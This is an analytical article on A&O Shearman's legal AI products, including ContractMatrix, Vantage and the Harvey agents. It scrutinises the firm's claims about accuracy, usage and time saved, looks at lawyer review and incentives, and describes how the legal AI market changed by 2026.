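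A&O Shearman's *Analyze Is The New ContractMatrix Module* (2025) reported that early adopters had found accuracy "exceeding 95%" with playbooks written by experts. This is one of the few accuracy figures the firm has given for its tools, but it is hard to interpret. The firm did not say how many contracts the figure covers, who judged the answers, or whether a missed problem counts the same as a false alarm. It advertised Analyze for any document type, language and jurisdiction, but gave a single accuracy figure for all of them.

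Even if the 95% accuracy figure holds everywhere, lawyers still have a lot to check. With a playbook of 40 points, the tool would get two wrong in an average contract. If the errors are independent, about 87% of contracts would contain at least one. A clause wrongly marked red takes a lawyer a few minutes to correct, but one wrongly marked green may cost the client a great deal, because the colours are meant to let lawyers spend less time on green clauses.

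Esi Armah-Tetteh, a senior associate at the firm, said that a laborious task could now be done "at the click of a button", and expected clients to use the module in-house. The firm promises that a lawyer will always review the output. But when a client runs Analyze itself, that lawyer works for the client, and A&O Shearman has no direct control over how carefully they review it.

In-house use also affects the firm's income. A client that can check its own supplier contracts may stop sending them to outside lawyers, and the firm then receives a licence fee instead of billable hours. This favours the firm when the work was too routine to justify its rates and would have gone to a cheaper firm or stayed in-house anyway. It is less attractive when A&O Shearman's own associates used to do the review.

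### What ContractMatrix earns

In November 2026 Wakeling put ContractMatrix's revenue in the tens of millions of US dollars, which could mean $20m or $90m. If that is an annual figure, it is about 0.5% to 2.5% of the firm's $3.7bn revenue. ContractMatrix is a success by the standards of the firm's earlier products. Aosphere's turnover was roughly $26m after two decades, and ContractMatrix has come close to that or passed it in under three years. But ContractMatrix's profit, unlike aosphere's, is not public. Its costs include payments to Microsoft and Harvey and the time lawyers spend building and testing it, which the firm could otherwise have billed.

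The firm also announced in November 2026 that ContractMatrix had grown ninefold in 12 months, but reports differ on the measure. Some describe it as revenue, while Chronicle.lu's report on the announcement describes it as demand for "ContractMatrix AI services". Demand is the safer reading, but it is a much looser measure, since it could refer to enquiries, users or documents processed. If revenue had risen ninefold to Wakeling's range of $20m to $90m, it would have been between about $2m and $10m a year earlier. That is possible for a product with few paying customers, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

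The word "services" may also cover more than software licences. By late 2026 the firm had contracts to provide AI-powered legal services to clients in several jurisdictions, and for these its own lawyers may run the tools and charge for the result. Vantage was new or not yet launched when the 12 months began, so part of the ninefold growth probably comes from a product that had hardly any users at the start.

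## How did its lawyers' expertise become AI agents and review tools in 2025?

ContractMatrix began as a better way for lawyers and clients to use their own documents. In 2025 the firm also began to build its specialists' methods into software, partly in Harvey's product and partly in its own. These methods included which clauses to look for in a loan agreement and how to compare them.

### The April 2025 agreement with Harvey

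In April 2025 A&O Shearman announced that it was launching four AI agents with Harvey, for antitrust filing analysis, cybersecurity, fund formation (setting up investment funds) and loan review. An agent splits a task into steps, carries them out and combines the results, whereas a chat assistant answers one request at a time. The firm planned to use the agents itself and to offer them to large companies, financial institutions and other law firms for a subscription or usage-based fee, and it would receive a share of the software revenue.

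Neither company disclosed the size of that share, the prices or who owns the finished agents. It is also unclear which company sells them. The firm's wording suggests that customers pay Harvey, which passes on a share, but Legal Tech Monitor's *Inside the agentic AI tools A&O Shearman built with Harvey* (2025) describes an arrangement that lets the firm license the tools to clients and other firms. By contrast, the firm had sold ContractMatrix as its own product.

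Early in any large merger, the companies may have to notify the competition authority of each country where their business is big enough, and the thresholds differ. The antitrust agent uses the companies' financial data to work out which filings they need across more than 130 jurisdictions. It also identifies missing information and drafts requests to each party for it. Law firms often do this analysis cheaply to stay competitive, even though it takes up senior lawyers' time. If the agent cuts the hours, the firm can earn more from the work without raising its price.

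Filippo Crosara, a leveraged finance partner, said the loan agent could review loan agreements, extract data and compare the results across portfolios. The firm's announcement contained no similar description of the cybersecurity and fund formation agents.

Wakeling said the agents "do in minutes what previously took several hours", but did not specify the tasks or say whether that time includes a lawyer's check. Wakeling also called them the first concrete legal uses of agentic AI in a multinational law firm. This claim is hard to verify because Harvey had started rolling out agentic systems the month before, as Artificial Lawyer's *A&O Shearman To Profit Share With Harvey on Agentic Tools* (2025) pointed out.

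### From loan documents to a checked report

The firm described the agents' method only in outline, saying that they break a problem into a plan, complete the parts and combine the results into a finished piece of work. The firm has not published the agent's design, so the following example uses invented figures to show how the method could work for loan review.

A credit fund has lent money to 60 companies. It wants to know how much more each company could borrow from lenders who would rank equally with the fund, since the fund would have to split any recovered money with them if the company failed. A lawyer uploads the 60 loan agreements and their amendments and asks the question.

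The agent first needs a plan, and a senior finance lawyer's knowledge matters most at this stage. A novice would find the clause that limits extra debt and copy out the number, but a specialist knows that the limit often depends on EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The definition of EBITDA may be 80 pages away, and it may let the borrower count savings it expects but has not yet made. The plan therefore has to include finding the limit, the definition and any cap on those savings.

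The agent then searches each agreement for the three items and extracts the wording, the figure and the clause number. Agreements express the same idea in different ways, so lawyers can help by listing the variants and testing the agent on agreements they have already analysed by hand.

Then the agent compares the loans. Suppose two of the borrowers have the same profit and the same expected savings:

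| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on extra debt | 100% of EBITDA | 75% of EBITDA |
| EBITDA before expected savings | €80m | €80m |
| Expected savings | €60m | €60m |
| Cap on savings that count | 25% of EBITDA before savings | None |
| EBITDA as the agreement defines it | €100m | €140m |
| Extra debt allowed | €100m | €105m |

Loan B has the lower percentage but allows more debt, so comparing the headline limits would have ranked the two loans in the wrong order. Lawyers also have to decide which differences to include in the report, because 60 negotiated agreements will differ in hundreds of ways that do not matter to the fund.

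Finally, the agent combines the results into a report, and a lawyer checks it. The firm promised "transparency and oversight", which in practice requires a reference from each figure to its clause. Rereading all 60 agreements would use up most of the time saved, so the lawyer would probably check a sample and any surprising results. That should catch some errors, such as a missed cap in Loan A, which would make the extra debt jump to €140m and might well prompt the lawyer to look again. But if nobody uploaded an amendment that changed the limit, the answer would be wrong even though every figure in the report matched its clause.

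The lawyers' contribution is known only in general terms. The agents came from senior lawyers working with Wakeling's team and Harvey, according to Legal IT Insider's *A&O Shearman partners with Harvey to launch practice-based workflow tools*. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said that the agents used OpenAI's latest generation of models and that the lawyers had trained them how to reason. "Trained" could mean anything from adjusting the model to writing detailed instructions for it. In an article on its AI work, A&O Shearman lists advanced prompt engineering (the careful wording of instructions to a model) and workflow design among its methods, so much of the expertise in its tools may be in written form. Written instructions are easy to correct and to move to a newer model, but they are also easier for a competitor with equally good lawyers to reproduce.

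### ContractMatrix Vantage

The firm also expanded its own product. Analyze checks a contract against a client's playbook, and ContractMatrix Vantage, which followed later in 2025, performs more complex legal analysis across large portfolios of documents.

Francesca Bennetts of the Markets Innovation Group said the firm was putting 20 to 30 years of its lawyers' legal, market and product knowledge into such tools. Lawyers design and test the functions. Bennetts said some colleagues who had been sceptical of AI became enthusiastic once they saw the results, and now encourage their juniors to use it.

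A&O Shearman has described one use of Vantage for a client. According to its AI practice page, the firm used the tool for a top US bank to analyse contracts against playbooks tailored to the bank's regulatory requirements. It did not name the bank or give the number of contracts, the time taken or the error rate. The *Financial Times* gave Vantage its 2025 European award for turning legal services into products.

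### A module for the EU's new lending rules

By late 2025 the firm was building a Vantage module for loan transfers under the Capital Requirements Directive VI (CRD VI), an EU banking law. Its regulatory and finance lawyers, working with the Markets Innovation Group, had already built and tested a prototype. Bennetts said the firm started the work before clients asked because it knew from experience how difficult they find regulatory change.

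Article 21c of the directive restricts banks based outside the EU from lending to customers inside it. They can still lend through an EU branch or an EU bank, as the Irish law firm Matheson explains in *CRD VI What lenders need to know* (2026). Otherwise they need an exemption. In an interview with Trade Finance Global, A&O Shearman lawyers Adam Harwood and Bob Penn discussed the exemptions, which cover services to other banks, services within a corporate group, and "reverse solicitation", when the customer approaches the bank on its own initiative.

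The restriction applies from 11 January 2027. Some older loans can continue under the previous rules, but contracts made after 11 July 2026 cannot, according to the Loan Market Association's *Alerts Archive* (2026). A bank outside the EU therefore has to sort its existing loans. It may want to move some to an EU branch and sell others, but loan agreements commonly restrict who can become the lender and specify when the borrower must consent.

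The firm has not published the questions its module answers. A useful review would presumably have to establish at least where the borrower is, when the parties signed and last amended the contract, whether an exemption applies, and what the contract requires before a transfer. A model can find most of these facts in the documents, but proof of reverse solicitation, where the customer made the first approach, is more likely to be in old emails than in the loan agreement.

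This kind of rule change suits the firm's method because thousands of contracts raise the same few questions. Suppose a bank has 900 loans to EU borrowers and a lawyer needs two hours to review each. That comes to 1,800 hours, about a year's billable time for one associate. If the firm's specialists spend 500 hours writing and testing the questions for a module, their work adds 33 minutes per loan. For a client with ten loans, it would add 50 hours per loan, and reading them by hand would be faster. Other banks face the same law and deadline, so the firm can also reuse most of the module.

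Wakeling had worked this way long before language models. In 2016, large banks were negotiating contracts with one another under the collateral rules that had prompted MarginMatrix. Risk.net's *Law firm of the year* describes how Allen & Overy drafted 30 provisions on a spreadsheet, which each bank switched on or off according to its preferences. Wakeling said this potentially cut months off the negotiations. The spreadsheet worked because lawyers had first reduced the negotiations to a fixed set of choices. A Vantage module needs the same preparation, but the model can then look for the answers in contracts that aren't standardised.

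The law on CRD VI was still unsettled while the firm was building the module. In January 2026 lawyers from A&O Shearman and Clifford Chance, another magic circle firm, took part in a roundtable on how Article 21c affects loan trading. The directive does not define "lending", so its effect depends on each member state's law, according to notes published by the Loan Market Association (2026). The method of transfer may matter too. An assignment passes on the lender's rights under the existing contract, but a novation replaces that contract with a new one, so an old loan might lose its protection. In May 2026 most member states had still not finished putting the directive into national law, and it was unclear how later changes to a protected loan would affect its status.

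Software has an advantage here because the firm can change a rule in the module and run all 900 loans through it again. But a mistake in the rule would also affect all 900. When several lawyers review contracts by hand, their mistakes are more scattered, and one may notice that a colleague has misread the law. The specialists' reading of the directive therefore needs more scrutiny in a module than in advice on a single loan.

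### Wakeling's case for partnerships

In 2025 Wakeling wanted the firm to remain a law firm that took innovation seriously, not become a software company. "Our approach is strategic partnerships with technology companies," Wakeling told Legal IT Insider. Wakeling said the firm would not imitate a Silicon Valley start-up by recruiting large numbers of engineers and data scientists.

Wakeling argued that the firm had "an astonishing level of subject matter expertise" from doing more deals than anyone else, and was only starting to use it. It was also going "toe-to-toe on technology". The next step was to expand in a decentralised way, which Wakeling thought would be very hard for a technology company without a law firm as a partner.

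Wakeling's AI advisory practice and the Markets Innovation Group then had about 30 people together, equal to less than 1% of the number of lawyers at the firm. Some of the 30 were lawyers who advise clients on AI law, so even fewer can have been building products full time. A team of that size could not write specialist software for every practice alone. It needed Harvey and Microsoft for the technology and the rest of the firm for the legal expertise. Peacock (2026) reported in *A&O Shearman announces new AI strategy, valued at $1.1bn over five years* that in November 2026 the firm formalised the lawyers' contribution by committing 3% of each practice's time to building AI tools.

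The strategy saves the firm the cost of developing its own models and lets it benefit when its suppliers improve theirs. Its weakness is that the suppliers can form partnerships with other law firms. In June 2025, two months after the announcement of the four agents, the New York firm Paul, Weiss (2025) launched workflows on Harvey that contained its own expertise. It had helped Harvey design the tool for building them.

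### Why sell know-how to competitors?

Clients pay A&O Shearman's rates partly because its specialists know things that other lawyers do not. If a smaller firm can subscribe to an agent that contains some of this knowledge, it can offer similar work for less. To come out ahead, A&O Shearman would have to earn more from its share of the subscriptions, which it splits with Harvey, than it lost in work. Kirkland & Ellis, a US rival, has taken a more protective approach. In June 2026 it launched a private equity fundraising tool developed with the software company Palantir on a proprietary platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland, Palantir Launch AI Tool Targeting Fund Formation Work* (2026).

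Artificial Lawyer doubted that A&O Shearman was giving away much. It expected the agents to do laborious fact-finding on regulatory compliance, which was likely to become a cheap commodity anyway, rather than the top-tier advice that partners most want to keep. It noted that law firms had sold products to other firms before without much effect, and saw a strong element of marketing in the announcement.

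This fits the antitrust agent, since law firms already do much of that work at low prices. It fits less well with the firm's description of the four fields as "high-value areas requiring deep legal expertise". If the agents contain knowledge that rivals lack, selling them gives up a real advantage. If they mostly speed up routine work, the firm gives up little, but rivals also have little reason to buy from A&O Shearman rather than someone else. Rivals may also hesitate to depend on a tool whose legal content comes from a competitor.

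The firm has not directly answered the objection about rivals. The closest it has come is a remark about clients by Alexander Behrens, who heads its financial regulatory practice in Germany. Behrens thought that lawyers do not take work away from themselves by giving clients legal AI tools. "If we don't offer this, someone else will," Behrens said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is forcing big law to rethink business as usual* (2026). Behrens also said that some clients now hire law firms just to check work done by AI.

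The same reasoning applies to rivals, and events since 2025 support it. Harvey now offers a library of more than 500 ready-made agents, developed with leading law firms as design partners, according to Harvey's *Automating law*. A&O Shearman could not have kept such tools off the market by refusing to sell its own. But this argument only justifies selling what others could also build, not knowledge that only the firm has.

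### What became of the four agents

No public evidence shows that any client or rival firm has bought one of the four agents. Neither A&O Shearman nor Harvey has named a customer or published revenue, user numbers or accuracy results for them. Legal IT Insider reported in 2025 that the set would expand to other practice areas, but in November 2026 A&O Shearman still listed the same four "initial" agents on its website, where it said that the firm and Harvey "are launching" them and invited readers to get in touch.

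Harvey's customer story about the firm includes figures for the use of Harvey and ContractMatrix but none for the agents, perhaps because Harvey wrote it before they were ready. On a shorter page on its website, Harvey says the firm's AI tools have automated tasks in mergers and acquisitions, antitrust and fund formation, and saved "thousands of hours", but it does not give a period or separate the agents from ContractMatrix. Even 9,000 hours would be less than three hours for each of the 3,500 lawyers mentioned on the page.

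The fund formation agent may already have a successor. Lewallen (2026) reported in *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools* that Harvey agreed in October 2026 to build a fund formation product with Latham & Watkins, another US rival. The product will combine agents with document analysis, project management and process automation, and Harvey could later market it to other firms. The A&O Shearman agent may cover a narrower task, and Harvey could sell both. But Harvey would have had less reason to build another product with Latham if the 2025 agent had already become its standard product for fund lawyers.

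## How widely were the tools used, and what did they save?

Usage figures for Harvey and ContractMatrix go back to 2023 and show use spreading from a minority of the firm to almost every lawyer. A&O Shearman's claims about time saved are much harder to verify, and the firm has published no usage figures for the four agents.

### Shearman & Sterling before the merger

Shearman & Sterling had plenty of legal software when it merged but, as far as the public record shows, no generative AI tool available to all its lawyers. In an article on its graduate recruitment site, Shearman & Sterling (2023) described systems that stored documents and records of past matters, and a search tool it hoped would combine them. Other software filled in party names and compared versions of a draft. The firm also used machine translation alongside certified human translators.

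Shearman & Sterling's closest equivalent to Harvey was the machine-learning contract analysis software it used in due diligence. These platforms make a first pass through hundreds or thousands of documents and flag clauses for a lawyer to read, but they do not draft replacements. The firm called itself an early adopter of them and had several years' experience with them.

The article does not mention generative AI, although Allen & Overy announced its Harvey rollout the same year. The article acknowledges that some lawyers had begun to turn away from legal technology as overhyped. The firm put new products through a "proof of value", a trial by the lawyers who would use them, and asked whether each would raise revenue, cut costs and reduce risk.

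Shearman & Sterling's publications on generative AI were advice for clients. *Leveraging the Broad Potential of Artificial Intelligence While Mitigating the Risks* recommended that companies set up a task force of business leaders, lawyers, compliance staff and IT specialists to vet AI tools. Shortly before the merger, the firm offered on its AI web page to help clients adopt the technology "responsibly and profitably". Its own lawyers may have tried generative AI without the firm announcing it. In 2023, some large US firms barred ChatGPT, while others allowed limited use.

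### Access in the merged firm

According to Harvey's post-merger customer story, 4,000 A&O Shearman staff use Harvey, compared with the 3,500 who had access in early 2023. The increase of 500 is smaller than the number of lawyers who came from Shearman & Sterling (somewhat under 900). But 3,500 and 4,000 are both round figures, and the merged firm has roughly 4,000 lawyers, so Harvey may have counted everyone with access as a user.

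A&O Shearman says all its lawyers had access to ContractMatrix by late 2025. The firm has not explained when the former Shearman & Sterling lawyers got the two tools or how it trained those lawyers. A library of English-law loan agreements is little help to a New York finance lawyer, so the firm presumably had to add Shearman & Sterling's own documents.

### Usage from 2023 to 2026

The published figures measure different things, so they do not form a single growth curve:

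| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 800 people | Daily users of Harvey | Allen & Overy |
| December 2023 | More than 1,000 lawyers | Users of ContractMatrix | Allen & Overy |
| May 2024 | 1,900 lawyers | Users of ContractMatrix | Microsoft |
| Undated, after the merger | About 2,000 lawyers | Daily users of ContractMatrix | Harvey |
| September 2026 | 96% of partners and 93% of lawyers | Users of the firm's AI tools | Chronicle.lu |
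| September 2026 | More than 558,000 "activities" | Use of ContractMatrix and Harvey | Chronicle.lu |

The 800 daily users in 2023 were about 23% of those with access to Harvey, which supports the founders' claim that almost a quarter of the firm used it every day. But before the merger, Allen & Overy said on its website that more than 3,000 of its lawyers used GPT-4-based tools in their day-to-day work. That was nearly all its lawyers, so the figure probably counts lawyers who had access, or at most those who used the tools occasionally.

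The two figures for May 2024 also differ. A&O Shearman's web page for the Markets Innovation Group still listed more than 1,000 ContractMatrix users, while Microsoft's account, which LegalTechTalk dates to 28 May, gave 1,900. The firm may not have updated its page since the launch.

The later figure of 2,000 daily users is harder to accept. It would mean that about half the firm's lawyers opened a contract tool every day, although many handle disputes or advise on regulation and may go weeks without negotiating a contract. Harvey does not define a daily user. If 1,900 people used the tool at all in May 2024, someone may have updated that number and added the word "daily" loosely.

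The September 2026 percentages are clearer, but they include any lawyer who used a tool at least once that month, even for a single summary. Some lawyers are on leave in any month, so 93% is close to the highest figure the firm could expect, and later percentages will be of little help in judging whether use is still growing.

About 3,700 lawyers (93% of nearly 4,000) averaged around 150 activities each with the tools in September, or seven per working day. In the 2022 trial, lawyers averaged less than one question a week. Even allowing for differences in what the firm counted, use has grown greatly.

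But reports of the announcement do not define an "activity". It could be a question, a processed document, or each step in a longer task. If a lawyer asks for three facts from each of 60 loan agreements, the firm could count that as one activity, 60 or 180. One project with 20 questions about each loan in a bank's portfolio of 900 could add 18,000 activities, or 3% of the month's total. The average of seven a day may therefore reflect a few very large jobs and many lawyers who ask Harvey something once or twice a week.

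A&O Shearman's lead in the share of lawyers who use AI at all also now appears to be small. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers and found that 83% used AI at work. The comparison is rough, because the survey and the firm's figure measure different things and lawyers who use AI may have been more willing to answer.

### Training

Training at Allen & Overy began with rules for using Harvey and advice from early adopters. By 2023 Francesca Bennetts of the Markets Innovation Group was also working with the firm's HR and training teams on the problem that junior lawyers may not learn some skills on the job if AI does much of the routine work they used to learn from. Bennetts told Allen & Overy that the firm would have to identify those skills and teach them deliberately, which she thought could make training more systematic.

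An associate who has compared 50 liability clauses by hand knows what a normal one looks like, and needs that knowledge to notice when a model gets one wrong. A course can cover the common mistakes, but it may not be able to replace the experience of reading many ordinary contracts. Harris-Davison said the firm's November 2026 plan would change how it trains its people, but the report of the announcement gives no details of the new training.

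Bennetts later said that the firm had provided "extensive training" and shared best practices. Vault, a US careers guide, offers some support for this, reporting that associates appreciate the AI tools and the training in how to use them. Neither Bennetts nor Vault says how many hours the training takes or whether lawyers must pass a test before using a tool on client work.

Training may not be enough to make lawyers comfortable with AI. Chambers' *AI in law firms* surveyed more than 8,000 associates at over 100 US firms between August 2025 and January 2026. On average, they gave their firms 5.5 out of 7 for investment in AI training and 5.4 for how far senior lawyers had embraced AI, but rated their own confidence with the tools at 5. The gap is modest, and low confidence is not always bad in a lawyer who has to check a model's work. Still, the gap suggests that firms have found it easier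 to provide training than to make associates confident in using it.

### Governance and lawyer review

Internal committees oversee AI across the firm's offices and practices. David Wakeling chairs the AI Steering Committee and also leads the group that builds and sells the tools, so he understands them well but has an interest in seeing them used. Microsoft says the firm's risk rules for ContractMatrix cover accuracy, copyright infringement and data privacy.

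Setting up these controls early may have helped the firm roll out later tools faster. Surowiec of BCLP, another international law firm, said in Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* that vetting products and arranging training and governance delayed adoption there more than any reluctance among lawyers did. Allen & Overy had done much of this work for Harvey by February 2023.

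The main safeguard is still the individual lawyer's check. In an early example, Peter Van Dyck, an intellectual property partner, asked Harvey for international case law in a patent dispute and sent the promising results to colleagues in the countries concerned for further analysis. They could tell whether a judgment existed and was still good law, which Van Dyck might not have known from Harvey's answer alone.

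In 2023 Bennetts said lawyers should use Harvey's output as "inspiration, not verbatim". ContractMatrix has made that advice harder to follow because it proposes wording as tracked changes. A lawyer can now accept a clause with one click instead of writing it afresh, which is convenient when the clause is right.

The firm also offers some automated help that companies can use without a lawyer present. A company answers questions about an AI system, and the firm's AI Classifier works out the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act. Van Dyck said that this normally takes legal teams hours of manual analysis, whereas business staff can use the tool without specialist knowledge. The lawyers' judgement is built into the questions and the rules for interpreting the answers, but if a user misunderstands a question, an expert may not be there to notice.

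The firm could test its review process without exposing client information by using ContractMatrix to record how often lawyers reject or edit a proposed change, and having a second lawyer recheck a sample of the changes they accepted. A high rejection rate would suggest poor output. A very low rate could mean either that the tool was excellent or that lawyers had stopped reading closely, and the second lawyer's check would help to tell which. No such figures are public.

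### AI use in appraisals and bonuses

Since the summer of 2026, A&O Shearman has counted lawyers' use of AI in their appraisals and bonuses. This gives busy lawyers a reason to learn tools that may slow them down at first, but it may also encourage use for its own sake. An associate could split one request into five, or ask for a summary of an email that takes a minute to read.

The firm replies that it weights tasks differently, so a review of a large set of contracts could count for much more than a short summary. That would make trivial use less rewarding. But these weights do not show whether a task was worth doing or whether the lawyer checked the result. Someone could still run a full review of a contract that did not need one.

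Other firms face the same difficulty. Simmons & Simmons, another London-based international firm, introduced a bonus scheme in June 2026 that rewards "meaningful" use of generative AI (Cox, 2026, *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme to reward ‘meaningful’ use*). The word "meaningful" addresses the objection, but somebody has to decide which uses qualify. A partner who supervised the work can judge this better than someone reading a usage log, though partners' judgments would be less consistent across thousands of lawyers.

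The September 2026 figures come from the period just after A&O Shearman began to reward use of the tools, so some of the 558,000 activities may reflect the new incentive. Because the reports give no comparable count from before then, the incentive's effect cannot be separated from growth that would have happened anyway.

The AI rule can also conflict with the firm's older billable-hours target. Vault reports that associates need 2,000 billable hours, along with at least 25 hours of free legal work, to qualify for a bonus. An associate who saves two and a half hours a week through AI would save about 115 hours over 46 working weeks, nearly 6% of the billable target. Unless other client work fills that time, using AI well improves one part of the associate's appraisal but makes the hours target harder to reach. LawFuel expected associates to wonder what would happen to their targets.

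### Two to three hours a week with Harvey

According to Harvey's customer story, the tool saves each person an average of two to three hours a week on routine tasks such as summaries, analysis and translation. The story does not describe how this was measured. The firm could have timed the same tasks with and without Harvey, or asked lawyers how much time they thought they had saved. It is also unclear whether the average covers everyone with access or only regular users.

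The claimed saving of two to three hours a week per person comes to 8,000 to 12,000 hours a week across 4,000 people. Over 46 weeks, that is roughly 370,000 to 550,000 hours, equivalent to the billable time of 200 to 300 lawyers. At that rate, the firm would save the "thousands of hours" cited on Harvey's shorter page within a week, so the two claims cannot both describe the tools' total saving.

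A saving this large might not appear in the firm's accounts, because lawyers may spend the time saved on other clients, on more thorough work or at home. The firm's latest results show flat revenue and higher profit, which could reflect lawyers doing the same work in less time, lower costs after the merger or higher prices for some work.

It is also unclear whether the claimed saving of two to three hours a week accounts for the time lawyers spend checking Harvey's answers. At the September 2026 rate of about 150 activities per lawyer a month, spending five minutes checking each would take 12.5 hours a month, or almost three hours a week. That would cancel the entire saving if the estimate excluded checking. Many activities probably need less checking than that, and some need far more. A lawyer can skim a summary for private use but has to read every word of a clause that goes to the other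 side.

### Seven hours per contract

The firm's best-known saving is seven hours, or about 30%, on the average ContractMatrix review. That would put the average review at about 23 hours without the tool and a little over 16 with it.

Twenty-three hours is about three days of a lawyer's time. That is believable for a long loan agreement or an acquisition contract that the two sides exchange several times, but far too long for a typical confidentiality agreement, which a lawyer might review in two hours. A 30% saving on that review would be 36 minutes, and a seven-hour saving would be impossible.

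The average saving may also be very different from the saving on a typical contract. Suppose nine contracts take five hours each to review and a tenth takes 188 hours, for an average of about 23 hours. If the tool cuts every review by 30%, the average saving is about seven hours, but the saving on nine of the ten contracts is only an hour and a half. The firm's average would be correct, but it could mislead a client who expected to save seven hours on each routine contract.

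The wording of the claim has also changed. At the launch, the firm claimed a saving of seven hours only for some contract negotiations. By May 2024 Microsoft was applying the figure to "the average contract review". This is a larger claim, because one negotiation can include several reviews, as well as calls with the client and new drafts from the other side. Harvey's customer story gives the saving as "up to an estimated 7 hours on average", which combines a maximum with an average.

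The savings figure stayed at seven while ContractMatrix went from 1,000 users to about 2,000 and the underlying models improved. New measurements would probably have changed it at least a little. More likely, the firm made one estimate in 2023, with the keen lawyers who helped develop the tool, and its suppliers kept repeating it. Trade coverage adds no independent support. Hickman's *A&O Shearman improves efficiency using new AI tool built on Microsoft Azure* gives the same user count and savings, and it appeared in a magazine published with Microsoft's support.

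To save 30% of the time on the whole job, ContractMatrix would also have to save a larger share of the time on the parts it can speed up. If half of the 23 hours goes on reading and drafting, and the rest on calls, advice and billable time waiting for instructions, the tool would have to cut the reading and drafting time by 60%. That is possible where a good precedent exists, but much less likely for an unusual deal.

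### What controlled trials found

Controlled trials give a better idea of whether savings like these are realistic. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 60 law students at the University of Minnesota four legal tasks each. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each student would do with GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing who had used it. Students were consistently faster with GPT-4, saving about 12% of their time on a client memo and 32% on a contract. The quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

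The contract result is close to the firm's 30%, and GPT-4 belongs to the same generation of models as the first version of ContractMatrix, so the percentage is plausible. The result does not support the seven-hour saving, because the students' assignments were much shorter than a 23-hour review and nobody was negotiating against them.

A later trial found larger benefits. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested 127 law students on six tasks. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on sources it retrieves. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity, which combines speed and quality, on five of the six tasks. The productivity gains were 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

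The firm's claim is fairly modest compared with the results of the 2025 trial. A lawyer who needs 30% less time to produce work of the same quality can do about 43% more per hour, which is near the bottom of the trial's range. Newer models have since overtaken both systems in the trial, so a new measurement at A&O Shearman might well show a larger saving.

The trial also supports the firm's decision to ground its tools in approved documents. Students who used o1-preview invented some content, while those who used Vincent AI produced about as much invented content as students without AI. But students may check less well than experienced lawyers, or gain more from help because they know less, so the results cannot show how a senior finance partner would do with ContractMatrix.

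Practising lawyers report smaller effects. Bloomberg Law concluded from its 2026 survey that AI was "not an efficiency bombshell", though it was not eroding lawyers' skills. The survey need not contradict the trials, which measured tasks that AI could help with. A lawyer's week also includes meetings, negotiations and phone calls. If the tasks AI can help with take nine hours of a 45-hour week and AI cuts that time by 30%, the lawyer saves 2.7 hours, or 6% of the week. That is within the range Harvey claims for A&O Shearman, but small enough that many lawyers would not call it a transformation.

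## How did the market for legal AI change around the firm by late 2026?

In February 2023 Allen & Overy could call itself Harvey's exclusive launch partner. By September 2026 Harvey had more than 3,000 customers, and two of the companies that supplied its AI models were selling their own legal tools. A&O Shearman's rivals could license the same assistant, and several of the largest had started looking for something that Harvey's other customers could not buy.

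### From one customer to 3,000

Ashurst, an international law firm, signed up for Harvey on 25 June 2024, according to Harvey's list of announcements. More than 525 people in 23 offices had tried the product first. They ran over 4,000 queries, or about eight each, so the trial, like Allen & Overy's, involved many people but little use per person. Ashurst then gave Harvey to all its lawyers and business staff, more than 4,000 people, and called itself the first global firm to roll it out across all its offices "from day one". Ashurst's claim to be first depends on the words "from day one", because Allen & Overy had announced its own rollout to 43 offices 16 months earlier.

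In December 2025, the international firm CMS extended its use of Harvey to more than 50 countries, according to Harvey. Over three weeks in January and February 2026, Harvey announced deals with seven law firms, including Corrs Chambers Westgarth in Australia and Kromann Reumert in Denmark. One of the deals was a renewal. In November 2026, London-based Addleshaw Goddard said it would give Harvey to more than 3,400 lawyers and business staff, as Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption* reported. Allen & Overy had announced a rollout of about the same size almost four years earlier.

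In June 2025 Harvey had over 330 customers, including law firms and other organisations, and investors valued it at $5bn, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant* (2025). By May 2026 it served more than 1,000 law firms, and its closest rival, the Swedish company Legora, served around 700, as City AM's *Elite law firm to splash £370m on building own AI tool* reported. In September 2026 Harvey raised another $550m at a valuation of $15.5bn. By then it had over 3,000 customers and more than $400m in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions), according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. The three Harvey customer counts cover different groups and are only loosely comparable, but they show very fast growth.

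Harvey's revenue is about $133,000 per customer, and its valuation is nearly 39 times revenue. Investors who pay that much expect Harvey to become far larger. It can grow by signing up more customers, charging existing ones more, or taking on a larger share of legal work. Higher prices would raise A&O Shearman's costs, and if Harvey took on more legal work, it might compete with the firm's own products.

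Harvey also sells to the law firms' clients. Ambrogi reported that Harvey's customers included 80% of the top 100 law firms, a fifth of the Fortune 500 and half of the Fortune 10. A company with Harvey in its own legal department can try a routine task itself before deciding whether to pay a law firm for it.

### When every bidder has the same tool

Suppose several law firms are bidding for a fixed-fee job. The job takes 100 hours without AI and 70 hours with it, and each firm wants at least $600 an hour (these figures are again illustrative). If only one firm has AI, the others must bid at least $60,000. That firm can bid $54,000, win the job and earn $771 an hour.

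Once every bidder has the same software, one of them will sooner or later offer $42,000, which still pays $600 an hour and gives the client the whole saving. A firm without the software would have to accept $420 an hour to match that price, so firms now have to pay for the licence to stay in the market.

Real competition is slower. Clients often choose a firm because it has done similar deals, and they may not ask five firms for a price. Two firms with the same licence can also get different results, because one has better precedents or more practised lawyers. But a firm that buys the software can't rely on the software itself to stay ahead.

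Some of Allen & Overy's early work also helped the firms that bought later. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an April 2026 essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, argues that the firm incubated Harvey by letting the company experiment inside it and work through what was stopping lawyers from using the technology. Harvey then invested in security, administrative controls and the separation of client matters. Ashurst and Addleshaw Goddard could buy a product that already had these features, and did not have to discover the problems first.

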